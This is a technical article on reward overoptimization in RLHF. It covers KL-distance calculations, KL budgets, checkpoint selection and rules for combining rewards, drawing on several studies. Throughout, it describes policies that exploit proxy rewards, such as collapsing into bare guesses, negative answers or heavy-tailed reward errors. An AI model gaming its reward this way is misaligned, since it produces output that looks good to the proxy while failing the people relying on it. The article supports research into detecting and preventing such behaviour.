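### How researchers calculate KL distance

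For best-of-n, the formula $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$ follows from ranks alone. Suppose that no two responses have the same proxy score, and let $u$ be the share of the starting policy's responses that score no higher than a given response. For a random response, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ responses, it has density $nu^{n-1}$, and the KL distance is the average logarithm of this density:

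$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The formula gives 1.8 nats for $n=16$ and 8.4 nats for $n=12{,}500$, the largest batch that Coste and colleagues used. It doesn't depend on the scores, so it gives every aggregation rule the same KL distance at the same $n$.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the formula is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. For large $n$, best-of-n almost always returns the better one, which puts the policy $\log 2\approx0.69$ nats from its start, while the formula grows without limit. The formula's error is at most

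$$2n(n-1)\,c,$$

where $c$ is the probability that two draws from the starting policy are identical. With $n=16$ and $c$ equal to one in 100,000, the error is at most 0.005 nats. With $n=12{,}500$, the factor in front of $c$ is about 312 million, so the bound no longer guarantees accuracy on prompts with short factual answers, which a model often repeats word for word. If the best possible response has a starting probability of 1%, the distance can't exceed 4.6 nats however large $n$ is.

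Yes-or-no channels make the formula less accurate, because many different responses get the same score. Suppose 60% of the starting policy's responses are neither correct nor brief, 25% are only brief, 12% are only correct and 3% are both. The table shows the result of best-of-16 with ties broken at random.

| Rule | KL by the formula | Actual KL | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 1.83 | 0.70 | 46% |
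| Sum | 1.83 | 1.29 | 58% |
| Gate | 1.83 | 1.62 | 93% |

The minimum gives 97% of responses a score of 0. In 61% of batches, no response scores above 0, so the choice is random. A study that matched these rules by $n$ would report equal KL distances, even though the gate moved the policy more than twice as far as the minimum did.

There is no such formula for trained policies, so researchers sample responses from the trained policy and average the log-ratio of their probabilities under the trained and starting policies. This estimate is correct on average, but it is noisy and can be negative. Coste and colleagues avoided negative values by averaging half the square of the log-ratio instead, which is accurate only when the two policies are close. If the trained policy always gives the same response, and the starting policy gave that response with a probability of one in 1,000, the true distance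 is 6.9 nats, but half the squared log-ratio of the whole response is 23.9.

Squaring also increases the estimate for policies that change unevenly. Suppose one policy has a log-ratio of 2 on every prompt, while another has 0 on half the prompts and 4 on the rest. Both are 2 nats from the starting policy, but the squared estimates are 2 and 4. Coste and colleagues note that their PPO and best-of-n results use different KL scales. The PPO plots extend to a KL of 150, and the best-of-n plots stop at 8.4.

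Some studies divide the KL distance by the number of tokens. This can change which policy appears to have moved further, as it probably did when Li and colleagues used KL distance to choose a gating channel.

The direction of the KL also matters. KL distance as defined here averages over the trained policy's responses, while forward KL averages $\log\frac{\pi_{\text{init}}}{\pi}$ over the starting policy's responses. For best-of-n, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds forward KL by $n-1-\log n$, which is 12.2 nats at $n=16$. This is much larger than 1.8 because best-of-16 almost never returns the lowest-scoring responses, and forward KL weights them by their probability under the starting policy.

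For a new exploit, the ordinary KL distance is instead larger than the forward KL. Li and colleagues give the example of a policy that puts 5% of its probability on outputs that were extremely rare at the start. Its ordinary KL distance is 0.70 nats, and its forward KL is 0.05 nats. Forward KL is therefore a poor measure for studying exploitation.

### The case for a common KL budget

Beirami and colleagues give the usual argument for comparing methods by KL distance: a policy close to its starting point has probably kept most of the starting model's abilities, so a good method should gain as much as possible without moving far. A second argument is mathematical. The optimal policy under a KL penalty has the highest average proxy reward of any policy at the same distance or closer. If training reaches this optimum for two rules at the same distance, any difference in gold comes from what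 the rules reward, not from a looser constraint or poorer training for one of them.

The argument against a common KL budget comes from Gao and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimize. Best-of-n stays close to the starting policy, and its KL distance grows roughly with $\log n$. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the previous one, and without a penalty the distance grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A comparison at 8 nats could therefore measure best-of-n after its gold score has peaked and reinforcement learning well before its own peak.

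Best-of-n is efficient because all of its KL divergence from the starting policy comes from favoring responses that the score ranks higher. Beirami and colleagues show that the selected response beats a random response from the starting policy with probability at most $n/(n+1)$, by the score used for selection. With 16 samples and no ties, best-of-n reaches this limit of 94% with a KL divergence of at most about 1.8 nats.

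Gao and colleagues also point out that some changes to a policy increase KL distance without affecting the proxy or the gold score, while a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour a lot. This can make comparisons between rules unfair even when the optimizer is the same. Suppose one rule includes a reward for a format that 2% of the starting policy's responses use. If the format is unrelated to quality, adopting it every time adds $\log50\approx3.9$ nats of KL distance. Under a limit of 5 nats, that leaves only 1.1 for improving the answers, compared with all 5 for a policy trained without the format reward.

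"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" suggests the proxy score as another measure of optimization. The gold-score curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when plotted against proxy score than against KL distance. Reinforcement learning initially needed a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold score as best-of-n, but its gold score later peaked higher. The proxy score doesn't help compare a sum with a gate, because their proxy rewards have different scales.

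KL distance is the most practical common measure for comparing combination rules when the policies are trained with the same algorithm from the same starting policy. Gao et al. warn about using it to compare different optimizers, but that doesn't rule out this use, and they found smooth, predictable trends within a single method. A difference between two rules at one KL distance may still reflect which behaviors each policy changed to get there, so full curves are more informative than a comparison at a single distance.

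### Why the same β gives different distances

Many studies compare rules at the same penalty coefficient $\beta$ rather than at the same KL distance. The optimal policy weights responses by $e^{R/\beta}$, so the distance depends on the reward $R$ as well as on $\beta$.

Take the starting shares from the best-of-16 example, with the gate $P(1+A)/2$ and $\beta=0.25$. The 85% of responses that are wrong get a reward of 0 and keep a weight of 0.85. The responses that are only correct get $0.12\,e^{2}=0.89$, and those that are correct and brief get $0.03\,e^{4}=1.64$. The weights add up to 3.37, so the share of correct answers is $(0.89+1.64)/3.37=75\%$. The KL distance is the average reward divided by $\beta$, minus the logarithm of the total weight:

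$$\frac{0.617}{0.25}-\log3.37=1.25\text{ nats}.$$

The table gives the same calculation for other rewards and coefficients.

| Training reward | $\beta$ | KL (nats) | Correct | Correct and brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum $(P+A)/2$ | 0.25 | 0.81 | 51% | 33% |
| Gate $P(1+A)/2$ | 0.25 | 1.25 | 75% | 49% |
| Sum $(P+A)/2$ | 0.20 | 1.25 | 62% | 47% |
| Correctness alone | 0.282 | 1.25 | 86% | 17% |
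| Sum $P+A$ | 0.25 | 2.52 | 87% | 81% |
| Gate $P(1+A)/2$ | 0.163 | 2.52 | 95% | 80% |

At $\beta=0.25$, the gate leads the halved sum by 24 points on correctness. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.20 for the sum puts both policies at a KL distance of 1.25 nats and cuts the lead to 13 points. If the gold signal counts only answers that are both correct and brief, the same change cuts the lead from 16 points to 2, so almost all of that 16-point lead came from the difference in KL distance.

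Writing the sum as $P+A$ doubles the reward, which has the same effect as halving $\beta$, and this reverses the result. At $\beta=0.25$, the sum is right 87% of the time and the gate 75%. When both rules are at a KL distance of 2.52 nats, the gate again leads on correctness, by 8 points, and the two are about equal on joint success.

These figures are for the optimal policy, which real training runs may not find. They also show that matching KL isn't enough to determine which rule is best. At 1.25 nats, training on correctness alone gives the most correct answers but the fewest that are both correct and brief.

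### What the penalty did in experiments

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like early stopping. Across several penalty strengths, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and a stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller distance. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. They left it out of all their other experiments and caution that its effect may be sensitive to the training settings.

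If that finding holds generally, unequal penalties don't matter much as long as researchers plot results by KL distance. They can matter more in a table of final scores at one $\beta$, which may compare a policy near its peak with one far from it.

Coste and colleagues found that the KL penalty needed to prevent overoptimization depended on the rule for combining rewards. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which substantially reduced the final gold score. With the minimum or the variance-penalized mean, 0.01 was enough and reduced the score little. A penalty that small does little by itself to keep a policy close to its starting point. It probably sufficed because these two rules already gave low rewards to responses on which the proxies disagreed, so the policy could gain less reward by moving further away.

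In their main PPO comparison, Coste and colleagues gave each method the KL penalty coefficient that produced its best final gold score. With noisy labels, this was 0.1 for the mean and 0.01 for the minimum, the penalized mean and the single reward model. Tuning each method separately shows the best it can achieve, but the policies can end at different KL distances, and choosing the coefficient requires gold scores, which a developer may not have. They partly addressed this by also testing a range of coefficients. The minimum and the penalized mean did at least as well as a single reward model at every coefficient tested, and their advantage was largest when the penalty was small.

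Wang and colleagues varied the KL penalty $\beta$ for each reward to obtain policies at similar KL distances, and their values are the clearest real example of how the same $\beta$ can lead to different distances. When they combined helpfulness and harmlessness, $\beta$ ranged from about 0.07 to 0.19 for the best weighted sum and from about 0.014 to 0.11 for the log-sigmoid sum. The log-sigmoid sum needed a weaker penalty because its reward levels off once a response is good enough, so the policy gains little by moving further.

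At equal $\beta$, the log-sigmoid policy would have stayed closer to its starting point and might have seemed to exploit the reward less for that reason alone. This can't explain its advantage in Wang's experiments, because it also won at matched KL distances. At matched distances in the single-property runs, it also had fewer responses with very low or very high rewards, which fits the claim that it improves weak responses instead of pushing good ones further.

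Their results also show that the two optimizers use KL differently. Best-of-191, at no more than 4.3 nats, kept the starting policy's tendency for helpful responses to be less harmless. Reinforcement learning, at about 14 nats, largely removed this tendency and produced responses with high combined rewards. The log-sigmoid sum gave more balanced responses than the weighted sum under both methods, so that comparison doesn't depend on assuming that a nat of KL has the same effect in each.

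### Win rate against KL without a reward model

DPO (direct preference optimization) trains a policy on preference pairs without first training a reward model. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, it minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether policies trained with these algorithms also overoptimize. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of $\beta$ for each. GPT-4 compared the summaries with reference summaries from the dataset.

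As KL distance increased, the win rate rose and then fell under all three methods. Gao's reinforcement learning formula, with the win rate in place of the gold score, fitted the results well. A quadratic curve in $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the shape of Gao's best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so these data can't show which formula is right. Each win rate came from 256 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way.

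The same $\beta$ again led to different distances from the starting policy. IPO generally stayed closer than DPO, and with the largest model it showed little or no overoptimization. The smallest model moved much further than the larger ones at the same settings and began to overoptimize almost immediately. A study that compared IPO with DPO at one $\beta$ would therefore mix the effect of the loss function with that of distance.

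Rafailov and colleagues explain why $\beta$ controls distance so weakly in these methods. The loss depends only on responses that appear in the preference data. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the data contain two comparisons, one preferring the first response to the second and one preferring the second to the first. The loss is lowest when the policy changes the probabilities of these two responses by the same factor, whatever the probability of the third. If all three were equally likely at the start, a policy that splits its probability equally between the first two is 0.41 nats from the starting policy, and one that always gives the third is 1.10 nats away, but both have the lowest possible loss at any $\beta$.

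One of their experiments resembles a comparison of aggregation rules. They added a length correction to DPO that gave the 2.8-billion-parameter model less credit for longer summaries. This changed the curve of win rate against KL but did not prevent overoptimization, and at small KL distances the corrected version did worse than ordinary DPO. A comparison at a single small KL budget would have favoured the uncorrected version without showing how the two compare at larger distances.

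### Large errors at a small distance

A KL budget is useful only if a policy that stays close to the starting policy can't gain much from errors in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this depends on how often extreme errors occur. With light-tailed errors, such as normally distributed ones, optimal policies can reach arbitrarily high true quality as the KL penalty is loosened. But when errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no better than the starting policy.

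Suppose the proxy reward is true quality plus an independent error, and under the starting policy the probability that the error exceeds $t$ is $t^{-3}$ for every $t\ge1$. An error above one million then has probability $10^{-18}$. Consider a policy that gives a response with such an error once in every 1,000 responses and otherwise behaves like the starting policy. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is only 0.034 nats, but its average proxy reward is about 1,500 higher. Its average quality is the same, because the error is independent of quality. If the errors were normally distributed, a policy at that KL divergence could raise the average error by at most 0.26 standard deviations.

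Some aggregation rules rule this out. A sum, minimum or gate of yes-or-no channels has a maximum reward, and the log-sigmoid sum cannot exceed zero. Taking the minimum over an ensemble gives much less protection. If five reward models have independent errors of this kind, the probability that all five exceed $t$ is $t^{-15}$. The policy in the example can still gain more than 1,000 points of proxy reward, at a KL distance of 0.20 nats instead of 0.034. That is six times the distance, but still tiny for a trained policy.

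Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models by searching for high-reward outputs, and the results were consistent with light-tailed errors. The theorem therefore describes a risk with rewards that developers may use in future, and it doesn't explain the overoptimization that Gao and Coste observed.

Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) replace KL distance with the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large increases in the probability of rare responses much more heavily. For distributions over responses it is

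$$\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{init}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2\right]-1.$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits how much a policy can gain from errors:

$$\text{increase in average error}\le\sqrt{\chi^2\cdot\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\text{init}}}(\text{error})}.$$

In the single-model example, the error has a variance of 0.75, so gaining 1,500 points from it requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 3 million. The example's policy has a divergence of about $10^{12}$, so even a weak penalty on chi-squared divergence would rule out that policy. The limit holds for any error with finite variance, including many heavy-tailed errors.

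Chi-squared is harder to use as a common budget for language models. It is always at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}-1$, so a policy with a KL of 30 nats from its starting point has a chi-squared divergence above $10^{13}$. Estimates from samples depend mostly on a few responses with extreme probability ratios, so two runs of the same evaluation could give very different values. Chi-squared can also rank policies differently from KL. In the table of rewards and coefficients, the gate and the sum both have a KL of 1.25 nats, but their chi-squared divergences are 7.5 and 6.8.

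### The gate experiments without a KL penalty

In the largest recent comparison of gates and sums, Li and colleagues did not match the policies by KL distance. They used no KL penalty, except in some additional runs with the plain sum. They report KL distance for the short runs that select the gating channel, but not in their main results.

Their theorem about symmetric rules also leaves out the penalty, and this matters for the result. In their model with $\eta=0.1$ and $\rho=0.9$, shortcuts earn only 0.045 more than attempts under the halved sum, yet they take over completely. If the policy starts with 45% attempts and 5% shortcuts, the ratio of shortcuts to attempts under the optimal policy with a penalty is

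$$\frac{0.05}{0.45}\,e^{0.045/\beta}.$$

Attempts remain more common whenever $\beta$ is above about 0.02. They make up 79% of responses at $\beta=0.05$ but only 9% at $\beta=0.01$. Harder problems require a stronger penalty. With $\rho=0.2$, attempts are more common only if $\beta$ is above 0.16. The gate favours attempts in this model without such tuning.

GRPO makes the right coefficient harder to find, because standardizing the rewards has roughly the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by their standard deviation within the group. On a prompt where the standard deviation is 0.1, a $\beta$ of 0.1 acts like 0.01. The same coefficient therefore gives a different effective penalty on each prompt, weakest where the rewards vary least.

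Matching the final policies by total KL would probably not have protected the sum either. In Li's smaller model, brief guessing probably takes less KL than learning to solve the problems (about 31 nats against 95), so a KL budget large enough for the model to learn the task would also have allowed the collapse into guessing.

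## How long to optimize and which checkpoint to compare

During training, researchers save checkpoints, which are copies of the policy at successive steps. To compare rules, they have to pick one checkpoint for each rule, and that choice can determine which rule looks better. A rule that improves the policy quickly may also start to make it worse sooner, so the gold curves of two rules can cross.

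### When two gold curves cross

Gao's reinforcement learning formula, $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$ with $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, makes such a crossing easy to calculate. Suppose a fast rule has $\alpha=1.2$ and $\beta=0.5$, and a slow rule has $\alpha=0.7$ and $\beta=0.25$. Their gold scores are equal when

$$1.2-0.5\log d=0.7-0.25\log d,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \log d=2,\quad d\approx7.4,$$

which is about 55 nats. The last column of the table raises the slow rule's $\alpha$ to 0.8, which moves the crossing to about 25 nats.

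| Checkpoint | Fast rule | Slow rule, $\alpha=0.7$ | Slow rule, $\alpha=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short run, 9 nats | 1.95 | 1.28 | 1.58 |
| Best checkpoint | 2.03, at 16 nats | 1.51, at 37 nats | 2.26, at 81 nats |
| Long run, 100 nats | 0.49 | 1.24 | 2.24 |

The fast rule does better than the slow rule in a short run but worse in a long one. Which rule does better at the best checkpoint depends on a small difference in $\alpha$.

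Two curves of this form cross exactly once unless they have the same $\beta$. Beyond the crossing, the rule with the smaller $\beta$ always has the higher gold score, however small its $\alpha$. That lead can be of little use. With $\alpha=0.7$, the slow rule's gold score drops below its starting value at about 270 nats, and from then on both rules produce policies that score worse than the initial one.

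In Gao's runs without a KL penalty, $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If both rules move the policy at the same speed and the fast rule peaks after 1,000 steps, the first two curves cross after about 1,800. Studies that stopped at 1,500 and 2,000 steps would then report opposite rankings.

The formula also gives the cost of stopping at the wrong time. Let $u$ be $d$ divided by its value at the peak. The gold score as a fraction of its peak is then

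$$u(1-\log u)$$

for every $\alpha$ and $\beta$. This stays above 90% for $u$ between 0.59 and 1.48. In KL terms, that range is 6 to 36 nats for the fast rule and 13 to 80 nats for the slow rule with $\alpha=0.7$. A developer who can't locate the peak might sensibly choose the slow rule, even though its best policy is worse.

### Choosing the best checkpoint

Comparing each rule's best checkpoint removes most of the dependence on run length. In effect, it tunes the length separately for each rule. But it requires gold scores throughout training, which a developer may not have.

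In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of changing the reward by training a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO for one pass over the training prompts. At ten checkpoints, DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, judged the policy against its starting point. The researchers then used AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate set of instructions, to test both the last checkpoint and the one with the highest win rate in those comparisons, with the same judge and a correction for length.

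| Method | Last checkpoint | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Two-output reward model (*ODIN*) | 0.0% | 69.0% |
| Log-sigmoid reward | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Average of five reward models' weights | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Reward rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Sigmoid reward | 70.8% | 69.4% |

The last checkpoints differ by 71 points and the best checkpoints by about 3. Fu and colleagues propose the sigmoid reward, which averages $\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$ over several reference responses, where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference response. This reward is bounded, so the policy gains little by pushing a high score higher. They acknowledge that it doesn't improve the best policy and argue that its benefit is giving developers more time to stop. When they trained for two passes instead of one, the rescaled reward and the averaged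 reward model also deteriorated, but the sigmoid reward held up.

Most of these methods transform one reward instead of combining several, so the table doesn't rank aggregation rules. It does suggest why *ODIN*'s two-output model could succeed in its original study and fail here. That study kept only the best policy at each response length, which is closer to the second column than to the first.

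Picking the highest of several noisy scores also overstates quality. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each measured score has an independent error of 2 points, the best will appear about 3 points better than it is. With 100 checkpoints, the bias is about 5 points, so a rule gains an advantage just from having more checkpoints evaluated. Fu and colleagues avoid this by choosing a checkpoint on one set of prompts and testing it on another. On the test prompts, the sigmoid reward's chosen checkpoint scored slightly lower than its last one, which suggests that differences of a point or so in the table are noise. However, DeepSeek-V3 judged both sets, so using new prompts doesn't remove any bias in the judge.

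A developer could instead stop optimizing when the proxy reward reaches a fixed value. In these experiments, ordinary PPO and several other methods began to deteriorate when the proxy reward reached about 6. But finding that threshold required a gold signal, and the threshold would be different for another reward model.

### Holding each reward at a useful level

Moskovitz and colleagues used the idea of a threshold to build a method for training on several rewards. They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. One reward was METEOR, which scores how closely the generated line matches the one in the dataset in words, synonyms and phrasing. The other gave a point when a classifier found that the line had the right intent, such as asking a question or giving information.

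Their gold signal was the average of six other text metrics, normalized to a common range. Three measured overlap with the line in the dataset, and three measured diversity and length. They chose these metrics so that overoptimization would appear with both channels, and say they weren't trying to model human preferences. The experiment can therefore test how well a method handles overoptimization, but it can't show how common the problem is.

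To find the thresholds, they trained policies on each of the two rewards, intent and METEOR, alone, with five random seeds per reward and no KL penalty. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. They pooled the measurements and fitted a surface that predicts the gold score from both rewards. The surface peaked at a combination that none of the runs had reached. The main experiments used thresholds of 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR.

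Moskovitz and colleagues then compared five training objectives:

| Method | Objective |
|---|---|
| PPO | Maximize a fixed weighted sum, with a KL penalty |
| PPO-SAT | Minimize a fixed weighted sum of squared distances from the thresholds |
| µ-PPO | Stay close to the starting policy, with each reward at or above its threshold |
| All-PPO | Maximize a weighted sum, with each reward at or below its threshold |
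| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the starting policy, with each reward exactly at its threshold |

ξ-PPO allows a channel's multiplier to become negative, so the policy loses reward if it pushes that channel's score past its threshold. The multiplier only falls toward zero in µ-PPO, and the intent score kept rising past its threshold under that method.

After 128,000 steps, µ-PPO and ξ-PPO had the highest gold scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead. All-PPO scored lower, probably because its multipliers and rewards oscillated during training. Thresholds from the joint surface worked better than those found separately for each channel. Lowering the thresholds by 10% made the gold score rise faster at first but level off lower, so even two versions of the same constraint can produce gold-score curves that cross. Raising them by 10% pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful.

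Moskovitz and colleagues also accounted for tuning. They chose the fixed weights for PPO and PPO-SAT from ten initial runs of each, and used ten runs in total to find the thresholds. Each method's weight search therefore had as many runs as the threshold search, though the runs may not have been equally informative. They fitted the surface to measurements from throughout training, whereas the weight search only had to identify the best of ten settings.

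They then trained PPO and ξ-PPO for 384,000 steps, with three seeds each, using the settings tuned for 128,000 steps. Training with the constraint remained more stable. This is good evidence that weights tuned for a short run can fail in a longer one, but it doesn't show that the constraint beats a sum tuned for 384,000 steps.

Another version adjusts the thresholds during training. It starts with a triangle of threshold pairs, checks the gold score at each, and moves the triangle toward better pairs. It performed well after one run of 256,000 steps, whereas ten tuning runs and a final run together take about 1.4 million. Moskovitz and colleagues caution that only a small range of threshold pairs was achievable, so the first triangle may have contained a good pair by luck.

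### When the proxy stays still and quality does not

Holding the rewards constant protects quality only if policies with the same rewards are about equally good. This assumption failed when Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the constraint in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They used an 8-billion-parameter gold model to label 30,000 comparisons, trained proxies of 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion parameters on those labels, and then optimized a 7-billion-parameter policy. The constraint kept the proxy reward near its threshold, but the gold score continued to change. Because the experiment had only one reward channel, they couldn't test how well the constraint balances several.

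Part of the explanation may be that the proxy becomes less reliable as the policy changes. Dai and colleagues also trained the proxy to predict the next token in its own training data. They call a token unsupported if, judging by those data, it had essentially no chance of appearing at that point. They paired responses from the training run with the starting policy's responses to the same prompts, and checked whether the proxy and the gold model preferred the same one. They agreed on 75.9% of pairs when the responses contained no unsupported tokens and 58.1% when they contained some. Responses with unsupported tokens became more common during training, so the same proxy score was probably less reliable late in a run.

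Counting unsupported tokens doesn't require a gold score, so developers might be able to use the count as a warning sign. In these runs, it rose sharply when ordinary methods overoptimized. Dai and colleagues also changed the training to assign a very low value to unsupported tokens, and the gold score then kept rising at all three proxy sizes.

### Smaller weights and later collapse

Run length also affects whether a small weight in a summed reward looks safe. Li and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the negative-answer reward at several weights from 0.1 to 0.5. Every run ended with nearly 100% negative answers and an accuracy of 2–3%, compared with 31% under the gate or with correctness alone. Smaller weights only delayed the collapse, so a weight of 0.1 could have looked safe if the runs had stopped early enough.

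With the same weight, the 4-billion-parameter model completed all 500 training steps. The final policy got 49.2% of single attempts right and gave negative answers 4.1% of the time, compared with 50.3% and 3.9% when trained on correctness alone. These figures show no sign that a collapse had begun.

But a collapse can be well advanced before it becomes visible. In the mathematical model of Li and colleagues, an update changes a response type's log-probability roughly in proportion to how often the policy already gives that type of response. If a rare shortcut has share $p$ and a constant average advantage, then $p$ grows in proportion to $p^2$, and

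$$\frac1{p(t)}\approx\frac1{p(0)}-ct$$

for some constant $c$. A shortcut that starts at 0.5% is therefore still at 1% halfway to takeover and at 5% when 90% of the time has passed. About 5% of the maths problems have negative answers anyway, so the overall rate could hide the early part of this growth.

A real network shares parameters across prompts, so it may not follow this curve, but the 30-billion-parameter model did collapse late in training. Under the equal sum with the negative-answer reward, its accuracy stayed within about 2% of the correctness-only result for most of the run. It then fell to 4.4%, while training on correctness alone reached 70.8%.

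The smaller weight could also have lasted, because the shortcut gains most in groups with no correct answer, and those had become much rarer. At the end of the 4-billion-parameter run, all four attempts failed on about 38% of held-out problems, so between 15% and 38% of groups of eight would contain no correct answer, down from at least 85% at the start.

Calculations by Li and colleagues for incompatible rewards support the same conclusion. When an attempt succeeds 30% of the time, an auxiliary weight of up to 21% of the correctness weight is safe if the policy already favours attempts, but no weight they tried is safe if it favours shortcuts. The 0.9/0.1 sum has a ratio of 11%, so learning the task first may protect the policy. However, on prompts where attempts succeed 20% of the time or less, the model predicts eventual collapse from either starting point. The 500-step result does not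 show whether the easier prompts would keep protecting the policy on the harder ones.

The brevity runs raise similar doubts about final checkpoints. In the smaller model, responses averaged 40 tokens at the end of training under the 0.9/0.1 sum and nine under the equal sum. The 0.9/0.1 sum may have had higher accuracy partly because its response length was still collapsing when training ended. In the 30-billion-parameter model, responses under the equal sum shrank to nine tokens early in training, recovered, and then oscillated until the end. Its final accuracy of 57.9% therefore depended on where in the cycle training stopped.

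### Training budgets in different studies

Most studies fix the length of training in advance, but they count it in different units:

| Study | Budget | Policies compared |
|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | 3,000 PPO steps | Final |
| Wang and colleagues | 20,000 steps | Several KL penalties |
| Moskovitz and colleagues | 128,000 steps | Throughout training |
| Fu and colleagues | One pass over the prompts | Last and best of ten |
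| Li and colleagues | 500 GRPO steps | Final |

These numbers don't measure how hard each policy was optimized. Moskovitz and colleagues count 1,280 steps for every round of sampling and updating, so their 128,000 steps equal 100 rounds. Learning rates, batch sizes and the number of updates per batch also affect how far a policy moves in one step.

A finding that a rule prevents overoptimization therefore applies only to the training length tested. In Coste's 3,000-step runs, the minimum and the penalized mean prevented overoptimization when combined with a small KL penalty. Dai and colleagues tested the same two rules with four reward models and found that the rules did not reliably prevent it. The two studies also used different policies, reward models and data, so training length is only one possible reason they disagree.

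### Retraining the reward model between rounds

Developers often collect new preferences on the latest policy's responses, retrain the reward model and optimize again, instead of optimizing against one fixed proxy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled them, and a new proxy of 70 or 160 million parameters learned from the labels. The policy then trained for 6,000 PPO steps with a very small KL penalty. Most results come from eight seeds.

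Retraining the proxy reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. In the first round, gold scores fell below zero at distances beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original policy each round kept positive gold scores at those distances. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. The best results came from training each new proxy on the preferences from all rounds so far, which also gave each proxy more data.

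Wolf and colleagues also compared ways of combining the reward models from different rounds. With 70-million-parameter proxies, averaging their scores was no better than using the newest one alone, and averaging their weights made little difference. With 160-million-parameter proxies, the mean and the minimum of the scores both did substantially better, and by the fourth round they did nearly as well as pooling all the preference data. How much an ensemble helped therefore depended on the number of rounds and the size of its members.

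Unlike the members of Coste's ensembles, these reward models were trained on different data, and the oldest was trained only on responses from the original policy. Under the minimum rule, a low score from the oldest model can give a later policy's response a low combined score, even if the response is good and just differs from that model's training data.

Stopping too late in one round can also damage the next. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous policy instead of restarting, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Starting each round from a mixture of the previous round's initial and final weights gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimized most did not recover. A rule that delays overoptimization may therefore have a larger advantage over repeated training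 than it shows after one round.

### Random seeds and tuning effort

Li and colleagues ran both the log-sigmoid sum and the equal sum, which are equivalent in these experiments. A run of each is effectively two runs of one rule, so comparing them provides an accidental test of how much a single result can be trusted. In the four maths settings with the smaller Qwen models, the two runs ended within one percentage point of each other in single-attempt accuracy.

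The equal sum and the log-sigmoid sum are effectively the same rule, but their results differed widely in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the brevity reward. The equal sum kept an accuracy of at least 55%, while the log-sigmoid sum collapsed into bare guesses and got no more than 29%. The gate reached 62.7%, so its lead was either less than 8 points or more than 33, depending on which of the two runs is used. The gate's much larger leads with the negative-answer reward, which recur across several models, are safer evidence.

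An occasional collapse is easy to miss with only a few seeds. If a rule collapses in 30% of runs, the chance of seeing no collapse is 34% with three seeds, 17% with five and 6% with eight. Averaging over seeds can also be misleading, because several sudden collapses at different times look like one gradual decline.

Unequal tuning can affect a comparison as much as seeds do. Li and colleagues used one learning rate and one number of steps for every rule within each setting. This shows what happens when a developer changes only the rule, but the shared settings may suit some rules poorly. The team also tried adding a KL penalty to the equal sum, with coefficients of 0.01 and 1. The policy collapsed as before at 0.01 and barely learned anything at 1. These two trials skipped the range of roughly 0.02 to 0.16, where a penalty starts to favour attempts in their three-response model.

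Tuning each rule separately gives a better estimate of what it can achieve, provided every rule gets the same number of trials and the final comparison uses new seeds. Verma's search agent varied by about five points between seeds. With that much variation, the best of ten equally good settings would look nearly eight points better than it really is. If only one of two identical rules were tuned, it could therefore look clearly better than the other.
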